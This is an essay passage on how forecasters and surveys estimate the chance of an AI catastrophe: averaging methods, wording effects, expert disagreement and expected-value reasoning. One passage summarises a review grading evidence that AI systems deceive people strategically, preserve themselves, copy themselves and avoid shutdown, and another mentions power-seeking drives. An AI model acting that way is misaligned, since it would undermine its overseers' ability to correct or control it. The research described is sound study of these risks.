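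The arithmetic mean is right if one of the two people has the correct picture and each is equally likely to be that person. Suppose that the first person is right in half of 200,000 possible futures and the second is right in the other half. The first half contains 10,000 catastrophes and the second contains one, which makes 10,001 in 200,000, or about 5%. This is the same calculation as for model uncertainty.

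The geometric mean of the odds treats both opinions as informative and gives more weight to the extreme one, on the assumption that a person needs strong evidence to reach 0.001%. It also gives the same answer whether people update on shared evidence before or after combining their estimates. Suppose both people learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The geometric mean gives about 1% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 26% if they update first and 34% if they combine first. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that under certain assumptions geometric averaging matches what a Bayesian would conclude from hearing other people's opinions, while arithmetic averaging can do so only in trivial cases.

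But one careless answer can distort a geometric mean. If the second person had said one in ten million, the arithmetic mean would still be 5%, but the geometric mean would drop to 0.01%. If they had said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever anyone else said. The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, since it hardly changes whether a sceptic says one in a thousand or one in a billion. The median, which most surveys report, is less sensitive to extreme answers, but with only two people it is the same as the arithmetic mean.

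Both averages can be wrong if the people have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 1% and each independently finds evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. Each now says 9%, so either average is also 9%, but someone who knew both pieces of evidence would say 50%. If they had found the same piece of evidence, 9% would be right.

On ordinary questions with known answers, the geometric mean of the odds has tended to be more accurate than the arithmetic mean. In one large comparison, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records mattered more than which average was used. But those forecasts ran only from 1% to 99%, so the comparison can't show how to treat a figure like 0.001%. For AI, the choice of average depends on what the disagreement is about. Someone who thinks either Yann LeCun or Geoffrey Hinton has basically misunderstood the technology should use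 the arithmetic mean of their estimates. Someone who thinks each has noticed something the other missed has more reason to use the geometric mean.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check in time

It would help to know whose estimates deserve more weight. For long-range questions, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. In the version that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe, the organisers randomly divide very accurate forecasters into teams that predict each other's median forecasts. The forecasters learn their scores within days.

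Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain when this would reward honest work rather than following the crowd. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious research. Any of these answers is stable if all three give it, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the others always does the research, and believe that careful research would lead everyone to the same answer, their best chance of winning is to do the research too.

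A June 2021 study tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about things like Covid cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. Some could win a prize for being close to the truth, some for being close to a group of superforecasters, and the rest only by lottery. The median score was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third, where lower is more accurate. Trying to match the superforecasters worked almost as well as trying to match the facts. It worked slightly less well on a second measure, which also took account of how people spread their estimates.

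This is good evidence for questions that research can answer within a month. But careful research may not bring people closer to the truth about AI extinction, and if it doesn't, forecasters have less reason to do it. They may also have an easier way to match each other. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's published medians give later participants an obvious number to start from, so their estimates could converge without anyone learning anything. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams may only reflect a shared mistake.

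### The objection that the numbers have no basis

Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these methods can produce an estimate of extinction risk fit for governments to use. In their view, a forecaster can convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, reasoning from a theory, or offering a personal judgement and asking the sceptic to trust it. They argue that all three fail for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor find no past cases suitable for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. They say that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are no guide to the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. They also find no adequate theory from which to calculate the probability. An asteroid is a physical object whose effects scientists can calculate, whereas the future of AI depends on inventions and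 on how people govern them. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how much computation a human brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these predictions far shakier than those about asteroids, and the predictions wouldn't show whether people would lose control of the AI.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants' written reasons contained few calculations and a lot of speculation, for example that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

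A good forecasting record wouldn't show whom to believe about extinction. Someone who predicts elections well hasn't shown any skill at predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always give the true probability, except that one never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster is worse, even with the logarithmic scoring rule. A person could therefore exaggerate small risks enormously and still have an excellent record.

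That number depends heavily on the choice of questions, because hardly any of the questions used are about rare events. On a list of only rare events, the logarithmic rule soon penalizes anyone who never gives a probability below 1%, but nobody has a long list of such events that resemble an AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor then give reasons why the estimates may be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why the estimates may be too low. They argue that people use the high estimates to justify restrictions, and that those who want to restrict others' freedom should have to justify their figures. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it doesn't help us tell whether the estimates are too high or too low.

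Shendruk, who called p(doom) a hunch with a percent sign, thinks a better method wouldn't help because there is nothing to put into the equations. She also thinks that combining the experts' figures just turns many baseless numbers into one. She is right that averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. It can cancel errors that differ from person to person, but nobody can tell how much of the error in extinction estimates is of that kind.

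The objection shows that these estimates shouldn't be trusted as much as an accident rate, and that forecasters who publish a figure should explain how they reached it. It applies to low estimates as much as to high ones, because if no past cases, theory or record can support 10%, none can support one in a million either.

### Why decisions imply a range anyway

People who decline to give a probability still have to decide what to do, and their decisions often limit what they can consistently believe. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a measure that would halve the risk of a catastrophe, and it values avoiding the catastrophe at $10 trillion. Halving a risk of p is worth $5 trillion × p, which equals the cost when p is 0.2%. If the government refuses because of the cost, it is acting as though the risk were below 0.2%, and if it agrees, it is acting as though the risk were higher.

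Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that making institutions robust against every kind of shock doesn't remove the need to estimate how likely each shock is. Robustness is expensive, so somebody has to set priorities, and that requires at least a tacit judgement of probability. Other people can criticise that judgement only if it is stated.

This reply shows only that people can't avoid relying on rough probabilities, not that those probabilities are accurate. The implied range also depends on assumptions about the measure. A government might consider the risk high and still refuse a measure because it doubted the measure would work or thought it unjust.

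Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that governments should also consider how their policies would work if the risk were high.

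They also approve of forecasting things that people can check, such as AI's performance on realistic tasks or its effect on jobs. Narayanan and other academics worked with Murphy and colleagues on the paper that introduced the expert panel, whose members make forecasts of this kind.

### Ranges, imprecise credences and graded plausibility

A person can also give a range instead of a single probability. Carlsmith's estimate ranged from 1% to 40% as he varied his assumptions, and the panel's ranged from 2% to 10% depending on the speed of progress. A range is most useful when the same decision would be right at every probability in it, because then nobody needs to narrow it down. The person should explain what the range represents, since it could reflect one person's changes of mood or disagreement among a hundred experts.

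Someone who gives a range may still have a single credence. If they think the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, their credence is about 5%, the average of the two. Philosophers call a state of belief that doesn't reduce to one number in this way an imprecise credence. A person with an imprecise credence of 0.1% to 10% doesn't consider any figure in that range more likely to be right than another. They can say that a catastrophe is less likely than a coin landing heads, because every figure in the range is below 50%. But they have no view on whether it is more likely than seven heads in a row, because that probability, about 0.8%, falls within the range.

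A person can update an imprecise credence by applying Bayes' rule to every probability in it. If something happens that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, a range of 0.1% to 10% becomes about 1% to 53%. But if someone tries to be completely open-minded by including every probability between 0 and 1, multiplying all the odds by ten leaves the range unchanged, and no amount of such evidence can narrow it. So a person who wants to learn from evidence has to rule out some probabilities at the start, and the ends of their range need as much defence as a single figure would.

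One can also judge the evidence without giving a probability. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including deceiving people strategically, preserving itself and copying itself to other computers. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They then graded the evidence on a scale from "highly implausible" through "speculative" to "highly plausible".

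The overall grade for loss of control was "weakly plausible". Strategic deception got the same grade and had the most supporting studies, but it was unclear whether the systems were pursuing a goal or repeating patterns prompted by the artificial set-up. The evidence on self-copying was "speculative" because the two available studies had conflicting results. Situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, was graded "weakly implausible".

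Uuk and colleagues stress that these grades describe the strength and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities. The grades help estimate the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, but not the prior. If two people both accept "weakly plausible", one could still put the risk at 20% and the other at 0.1%, if those were roughly their estimates before they read the studies.

The grades are also limited because the review covers only systems available up to the middle of 2025, so it is more than a year behind the most capable ones. A fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties might itself be too dangerous to run, so the evidence could stay weak even if the danger were real. On the other hand, studies with striking results attract more attention and were more likely to be included, and even so, no grade was higher than "weakly plausible".

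## How the numbers change with the question and the person asked

The same people can give very different probabilities of extinction depending on how they are asked. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates as part of its work on the 2022 tournament. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The tournament's experts gave similar medians (6% and 3%), while the superforecasters' were lower (1% and 0.38%).

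In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first listed ten known odds, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn growing up to be US president. It then asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time the median for human extinction was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than the earlier 5%. The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%. People are unlikely to have changed their minds by that much, so most of the drop must come from the change in the question.

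### What the format may do to an answer

Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely will probably write 1, 2 or 5 when asked for a percentage, because going below 1 takes a decimal point and perhaps several zeros. Odds make small chances easier to express, since people know "one in a million" from lotteries. The examples about lightning deaths and future presidents may have mattered just as much, because they reminded people how rare some things are.

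The institute changed the format and the examples together, so we can't tell from its surveys which of them changed the answers. It would help to also test percentages with rare examples (about 0.0003% for lightning) and odds with common ones (1 in 6 for a particular roll of a die). The choice of examples might also matter when people compare a catastrophe with runs of coin flips, since a list that stops at three heads in a row might get a different answer from one that goes on to twenty.

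People do overestimate small percentages in other surveys. *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) discusses a YouGov survey in which Americans estimated what share of the population belongs to various groups. The median guess was 12% for transgender people and 19% for households with an income over $500,000, though each group makes up only about 1%. The true shares are known, so the guesses were clearly too high, although respondents were estimating shares of a population rather than chances of an event.

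*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes one cause, an end-of-scale effect. If the right answer is close to zero, most errors will be overestimates because there is hardly any room to err downwards. But a few large errors would affect the average much more than the median. If 90 people out of 100 say 0.1% and the other ten say 10%, the average is about 1.1% but the median is still 0.1%. For the median to reach 5%, at least half the respondents must say 5% or more. That could happen if people hedge. Someone who is 90% inclined to say "practically zero" and 10% inclined to guess fifty-fifty might settle on 5%.

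A sceptic can't use this effect to show that the real risk is tiny, because the effect is large only when the right answer is close to zero, and people disagree about whether it is.

Answers can also depend on whether people respond in words or percentages. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* compares two surveys. In the earlier one, an estimated 66% of American adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely" in the next ten years. The later one asked for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 15% and the average 26%. The longer period explains some of the gap, but 46% also chose "not at all likely" for the next fifty years, and few people would use those words for a 15% chance of death.

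### Whether experts are affected

The institute tried the odds version only on the public. One of its staff, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts had already thought the question through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect much smaller than 600,000-fold could still matter. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' figure of 3% by a factor of 10,000, it would become about 1 in 330,000.

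A little evidence suggests that superforecasters' answers are steadier. When the organisers asked again about human extinction caused by AI in a later survey, the superforecasters' median was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% in the tournament. But the respondents may not have been exactly the same people, and they gave percentages both times, so the comparison doesn't test whether a different answer format would change their estimates.

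Other people's numbers may also have influenced participants' answers. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and "0 to 10%". The AI experts' median of 3% is not far from the most common figure on the list. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that the list had kept some people's estimates low, because they took 10% to be the doomsayers' figure and didn't want to look crazier than that. The list could therefore have lowered some people's answers while raising others'.

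Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, described the institute's plans to study whether top forecasters could judge very small probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether it helped to ask if a risk was higher or lower than, for example, that of being struck by lightning. This matters for policy because some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as though it were 0.001%.

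A reader replied that people probably make this mistake mostly in one direction, because hardly anyone thinks about chances as small as 0.000001%, so 0.001% feels like the bottom of the scale. The reader suggested first asking for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on), then narrowing it down.

Another reader doubted that forecasters had pictured the right event. The tournament counted a disaster as extinction only if it left fewer than 5,000 survivors, which means killing about 99.99994% of 8 billion people. A forecaster might instead have imagined a disaster that kills 99.99%, which is presumably more likely but would leave 800,000 survivors.

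Even *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a defence of superforecasting against criticism by Nassim Taleb and others, concedes that it is unclear how much the methods improve judgements of rare, high-impact events.

### The spread within a group

A median can make a group look more united than it is. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the highest answer was 100 billion times the lowest, excluding those who said exactly zero. David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million struck many readers as absurdly low, but it would not have put him among the most sceptical tenth of this group. He was, however, estimating a different outcome by an earlier date.

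The factor of 100 billion depends on the two most extreme answers, and one careless answer could have produced it. Leaving out the top and bottom 5% gives a more reliable measure. For superforecasters and experts together, again excluding answers of zero, the remaining answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%, a factor of roughly 390,000.

Much of this spread is among tiny numbers. A person who wrote one in a billion probably didn't disagree in any meaningful way with a person who wrote one in a trillion. The ratio between 0.4% and 20% is much smaller, but the people on each side of that disagreement expect different futures. Some participants also weren't estimating in the usual sense. One participant recalled a teammate who held that humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world.

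The 29 AI experts disagreed less. Apart from two outliers, their answers ran from about one in a thousand to near certainty. They were further from the superforecasters on the near future than on the distant one:

| Median chance of AI extinction | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| By 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | about 37 |
| By 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | about 8 |

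A comparison that uses only the figures for 2100 therefore understates how far apart the two groups were.

### Who is in the room

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for people who work on threats to humanity's survival surveyed attendees. The median answer among the 59 who agreed to publish theirs was 25%, more than eight times the AI experts' median in the tournament. The average was 34%, and nobody said less than 5%.

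The summit asked a broader question, about human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Others counted a world run by machines as disempowerment only if human values had lost their influence.

The larger problem is that few people who think the risk is negligible attend such a summit. They seldom spend their careers on the subject, and the organisers don't invite many of them. A critic complained that the organisers had chosen people partly for agreeing with one cluster of opinion, had given them essays from that cluster to read, and had then reported that leaders in the field agreed. One of the organisers accepted that the group leaned towards that cluster but thought the essays had made less difference,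 since many people had made up their minds before reading them.

Suppose 1,000 people look into the danger from AI, and 60 of them come away worried if the danger is small, but 600 do if it is large. A summit with 60 places for worried people would be full in either case, and a survey of those attending would give much the same result. The survey would miss the people who looked into the question and lost interest, and someone would have to count them to tell the two cases apart.

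Selection may also have raised the experts' estimates in the tournament. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common.

In other groups, selection probably lowers the estimates. People who think AI might kill everyone are less likely to take a job building it, though some do. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, mention career choice as one reason AI researchers' estimates might be too low. They cite a 2023 survey in which researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Superforecasters earn their title on short-range questions, where expecting little change is usually right, so the selection may favour people who expect little change in general.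 But the most sceptical people often refuse to give a number, as Yann LeCun has, so the averages leave them out.

### Two attempts at persuasion

If people disagreed only because they had heard different arguments, talking to each other should bring their views closer. In the 2022 tournament, participants had four months and prizes for persuasive reasoning, but Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially moved the other. Critics blamed the tournament's design. Peter McCluskey, the unusually worried superforecaster, thought discussion had stopped being productive after a couple of weeks and that the organisers had spread it over too many questions, 59 in all. His main success was with a participant who couldn't see how a machine could understand causes. McCluskey pointed them to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, and they came to think the problem might be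 solvable.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people, and asked only whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population under a million, or the world economy under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the exercise an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them.

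The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Over eight weeks the two groups argued on a forum and held fortnightly calls in pairs, usually with a moderator. On these calls each person had to summarise the other's view, and the pair then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The sceptics also read the case for concern and questioned specialists in AI risk.

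| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

By the end of the project, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. The two groups' estimates had moved slightly closer, mostly because six people in the concerned group lowered theirs and nobody in it raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, a development outside the project. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates on reflection and four lowered them.

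Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of the other's case mostly matched what the other group had written. The concerned participants knew the sceptics thought that extinction would take many steps, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew the concerned group thought that AI was advancing fast, that aligning it would be technically difficult, and that developers had incentives to be careless.

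Different expectations for the next few years explain little of the disagreement either. One of the best questions the participants found was whether evaluators such as METR would discover before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if evaluators discovered this, and the concerned group would worry less if they didn't. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The concerned group cared most about whether researchers could align AI, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real cases of machines seeking power.

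The groups were much closer on the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outdo people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery over the next thousand years. That is a wider set of disasters than the main question covered, so the agreement is less striking than it looks. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Some sceptics thought that machines would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, or that a long list of tasks would still require people.

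Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to different general views of the world. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived on their continents. Both observations are true, and after eight weeks of discussion the groups still disagreed about which one applies better to AI.

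People in both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. They may have wanted to conform, or they may have seen a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, though they couldn't separate the two.

The word "sceptic" can mislead, because many in that group considered their own figures worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%.

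### How much familiarity matters

People worried about an AI catastrophe often suspect that sceptics don't know the arguments for concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this on 111 people with training or experience in AI, about two thirds of them academics. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives a machine reason to seek power. Only 21% of respondents said they knew this claim well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

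Respondents who knew more about AI safety were somewhat more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. But the links were modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

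Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read it. The sample included safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship, who would be both knowledgeable and worried even if the two were unrelated among everyone else. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. People can also grasp an idea without knowing its name. 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although most of the sample didn't know the term for the argument behind this.

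Field gave each participant one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and found no significant effect on their opinions. The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence against unfamiliarity as the main explanation, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their minds. But they were a small group chosen for their scepticism, and experts who have never encountered the arguments might respond differently.

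People new to the subject can change their estimates after hearing the arguments. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk, then answered questions and counterarguments for about 50 minutes. Kestin and Soares compared 89 audience members' answers from before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming nobody restrained the AI companies, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

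The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, the speaker helped to write the study, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him. Still, the result is what one would expect if arguments work mainly on people who haven't heard them before. Unlike in Field's survey, people who knew more about the subject did not start out more worried. Afterwards they were less worried than the newcomers, who had also gained the most confidence in their answers. An hour with a persuasive advocate for either side is a poor basis for that confidence.

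### Whether to move towards people who disagree

Philosophers who write about disagreement often use the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each person's share, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Until they check, each should be much less sure of their answer than before. But if one of them gets $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can reasonably stick to $43.

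The disagreement about AI catastrophe looks more like $43 against $45 than like the $450, though a person who finds catastrophe absurd may feel that a colleague's 25% is like the $450. The friend would give up $450 as soon as somebody pointed out the total. In the adversarial collaboration, capable people spent weeks pointing out what they took to be each other's mistakes, and few withdrew anything. Unlike the disagreement over the bill, though, theirs can't be settled by redoing the sum.

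Some philosophers think that people in this position should move to roughly the midpoint between their estimates. Others think that whoever reasoned better from the evidence may keep their estimate, which is little help to someone who can't tell whether they did. The first view is also hard to apply, because the midpoint depends on how it is calculated. For the final medians of 0.12% and 20%, averaging the probabilities gives about 10%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7%.

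An estimate between those of the experts and the accurate forecasters could also be wrong. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, told 80,000 Hours in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the tournament's purpose was to make people's starting beliefs explicit, and that both groups might be mistaken. Both erred in the same direction about AI's progress in mathematics, so the truth wasn't between their forecasts.

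People who have only their first reaction haven't done the calculation that both friends have, and they have more reason to change their estimate than someone who has studied the question. If they put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in a billion because it sounds ridiculous, they are a thousand times below the most dismissive participant at the end of the collaboration, and at 95% they would be far above the most alarmed. This doesn't prove either estimate wrong, since the institute chose who took part, but anyone who holds one would need a reason that 22 people missed in two months of arguing.

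How much another person's view should change an estimate depends on why they hold it. A friend who became worried after examining the evidence provides more information than one who became worried because everyone at work was. The same is true of friends who laugh at the idea.

### Which numbers the instability discredits

The wording experiment shows that the public's 2% estimate is weak evidence, but it casts the same doubt on their estimate of 1 in 30 million. Both came from people who had probably never considered the question, and each format seems to have suggested an answer. The experiment therefore doesn't prove, as is sometimes claimed, that high estimates of AI risk are an illusion created by asking for percentages.

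The experiment might explain why both figures are as high as they are, but it can't explain why the AI experts' figure was eight times the superforecasters', since both groups answered in percentages. The doubt is greatest for estimates of a few per cent, because people give these to things they consider very unlikely but don't want to call impossible. The end-of-scale effect is a less convincing explanation for estimates of 20% or 50%, which are well away from both ends of the scale. Selection and shared reading are better reasons for doubting estimates that high.

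Tiny estimates are also unstable because people have no experience to help them decide how many zeros to write. Most of the hundred-billion-fold spread among superforecasters' estimates lies below 1%. Someone who says one in ten million may be right that the risk is very small, but the exact figure is probably arbitrary.

A person can try the experiment on themselves by giving their estimate as a percentage and, some days later, as odds. Suppose they answer 5% and then 1 in 15 million. The first answer implies that human extinction by 2100 is more likely than a fair coin landing heads five times in a row, and the second that it is less likely than a randomly chosen baby becoming president of the United States. Someone who can't accept either implication should discard both numbers and start again from the evidence.

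Discarding a number doesn't make the risk zero or make 5% the safe choice. The person should average the two answers only if each has some evidence behind it. They should leave out a 5% they wrote only because it was a small round number, or a 1 in 15 million they picked because it came just after the baby and the president.

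## What a small chance of a very large loss should do to decisions

Someone who rejects a badly made estimate of the risk still has to decide what to do about the risk. The size of the possible loss matters to that decision, but it isn't evidence of how likely the loss is. An asteroid big enough to kill everyone is no more likely to hit the Earth than it would be if nobody lived here. People who worry about AI sometimes answer doubts about the probability of a catastrophe by saying that if the doubters are wrong, everybody dies. That gives the doubters a reason to check their reasoning, but not a reason to think it's mistaken.

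Suppose a house-buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that the foundations are failing. Repairing them would cost $200,000, and a surveyor charges $500 to check. The expected loss is $2,000, so the survey is worth its price if a bad report would stop the purchase. If there were the same 1% chance that a toaster was faulty, it would not be worth paying $500 to find out, because the answer could save the buyer far less money.

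Gowers reasons in this way about AI. Jacob Tsimerman asked him to join the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Tsimerman had won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then given up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers agreed to join, although he is not an expert and was less worried than Tsimerman. He didn't know how worried he should be, and with so much at stake he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question.

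Some philosophers go further and hold that the stakes affect whether a person knows something, a view called pragmatic encroachment. In their standard example, a couple with a cheque to pay in drive past a bank on Friday, see a long queue and decide to come back on Saturday, because the husband remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on when they pay in the cheque, he seems to know that the bank will be open. If they will lose their house unless they pay it in by Monday, he seems not to know, even though his evidence is the same, and he had better go in and ask.

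Its opponents say the husband knows in both cases but should check before relying on that knowledge when the stakes are high. For AI, the two sides give much the same advice. A sceptic may be entitled to say "I know that won't happen" over dinner but not when drafting a law. Neither side thinks the stakes should change anyone's credence, so a husband who was 97% sure of the bank's hours should stay 97% sure. The view that knowledge depends on the stakes also makes it harder to claim to know that AI will kill everyone when arguing for a ban on AI that might cure diseases.

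### Gowers's sum

Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure comes from multiplying 0.001 by 8.2 billion people, which gives 8.2 million, so the 0.1% must mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 5% to 4.9%. A relative reduction of 0.1%, from 5% to 4.995%, would save about 410,000 lives in expectation.

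The expected number of lives saved depends on how much an action changes the risk. Someone who put the risk at 50% but could not change it would save nobody in expectation. Gowers offers the 0.1 points as an illustration, without evidence that mathematicians could achieve that reduction. Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

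The word "expected" can also mislead, because the work would never save exactly eight million people. It makes no difference in 999 cases out of 1,000 and saves everyone in the other. Kosonen (2025) gives a smaller example in *Expected Value Fanaticism*. One charity will certainly save one life, and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so a person who maximises expected value gives to it, although it will probably save nobody. That policy works well for someone who can make many such gifts, because the results average out, but humanity can go extinct only once.

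Even so, the calculation can support fairly ordinary spending. A summary of Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* gives an estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety would cut the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. That would save about 82,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $12,000 each, not counting people not yet born. American regulators routinely approve safety rules that cost millions of dollars for each life saved. The estimated risk reduction is only a judgement, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the spending would still meet the regulators' standard.

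### Pascal's mugging

The standard objection to such sums is that the same arithmetic would oblige people to hand their money to anyone with a sufficiently extravagant story. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue with the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal:

1. An unarmed mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much tomorrow. Pascal refuses, and puts the chance that the man will keep his word at 1 in 1,000.
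2. The mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal refuses again, because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres. The bigger promise is less credible.
3. The mugger now says that he has magic powers and can grant any number of extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will deliver, at 1 in 10 quadrillion.
4. The money is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he values a thousand happy days exactly a thousand times as much as one. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would therefore make the exchange fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, an expected gain of 100 days for the price of one.
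5. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

Pascal had a good answer to the offer of 20,000 livres but did not use it again. If his credence fell tenfold whenever the promise grew tenfold, no promise would be large enough to persuade him. Yudkowsky's version is meant to rule this answer out. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, each extra arrow repeats the previous operation, so 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 3^27 (about 7.6 trillion), and 3^^^3 is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high. The number in the threat is vastly larger still, but takes only six symbols to write. On one influential theory, the prior for a hypothesis depends on the length of its shortest description, so adding a few symbols can increase the stakes by a far larger factor than it reduces the probability.

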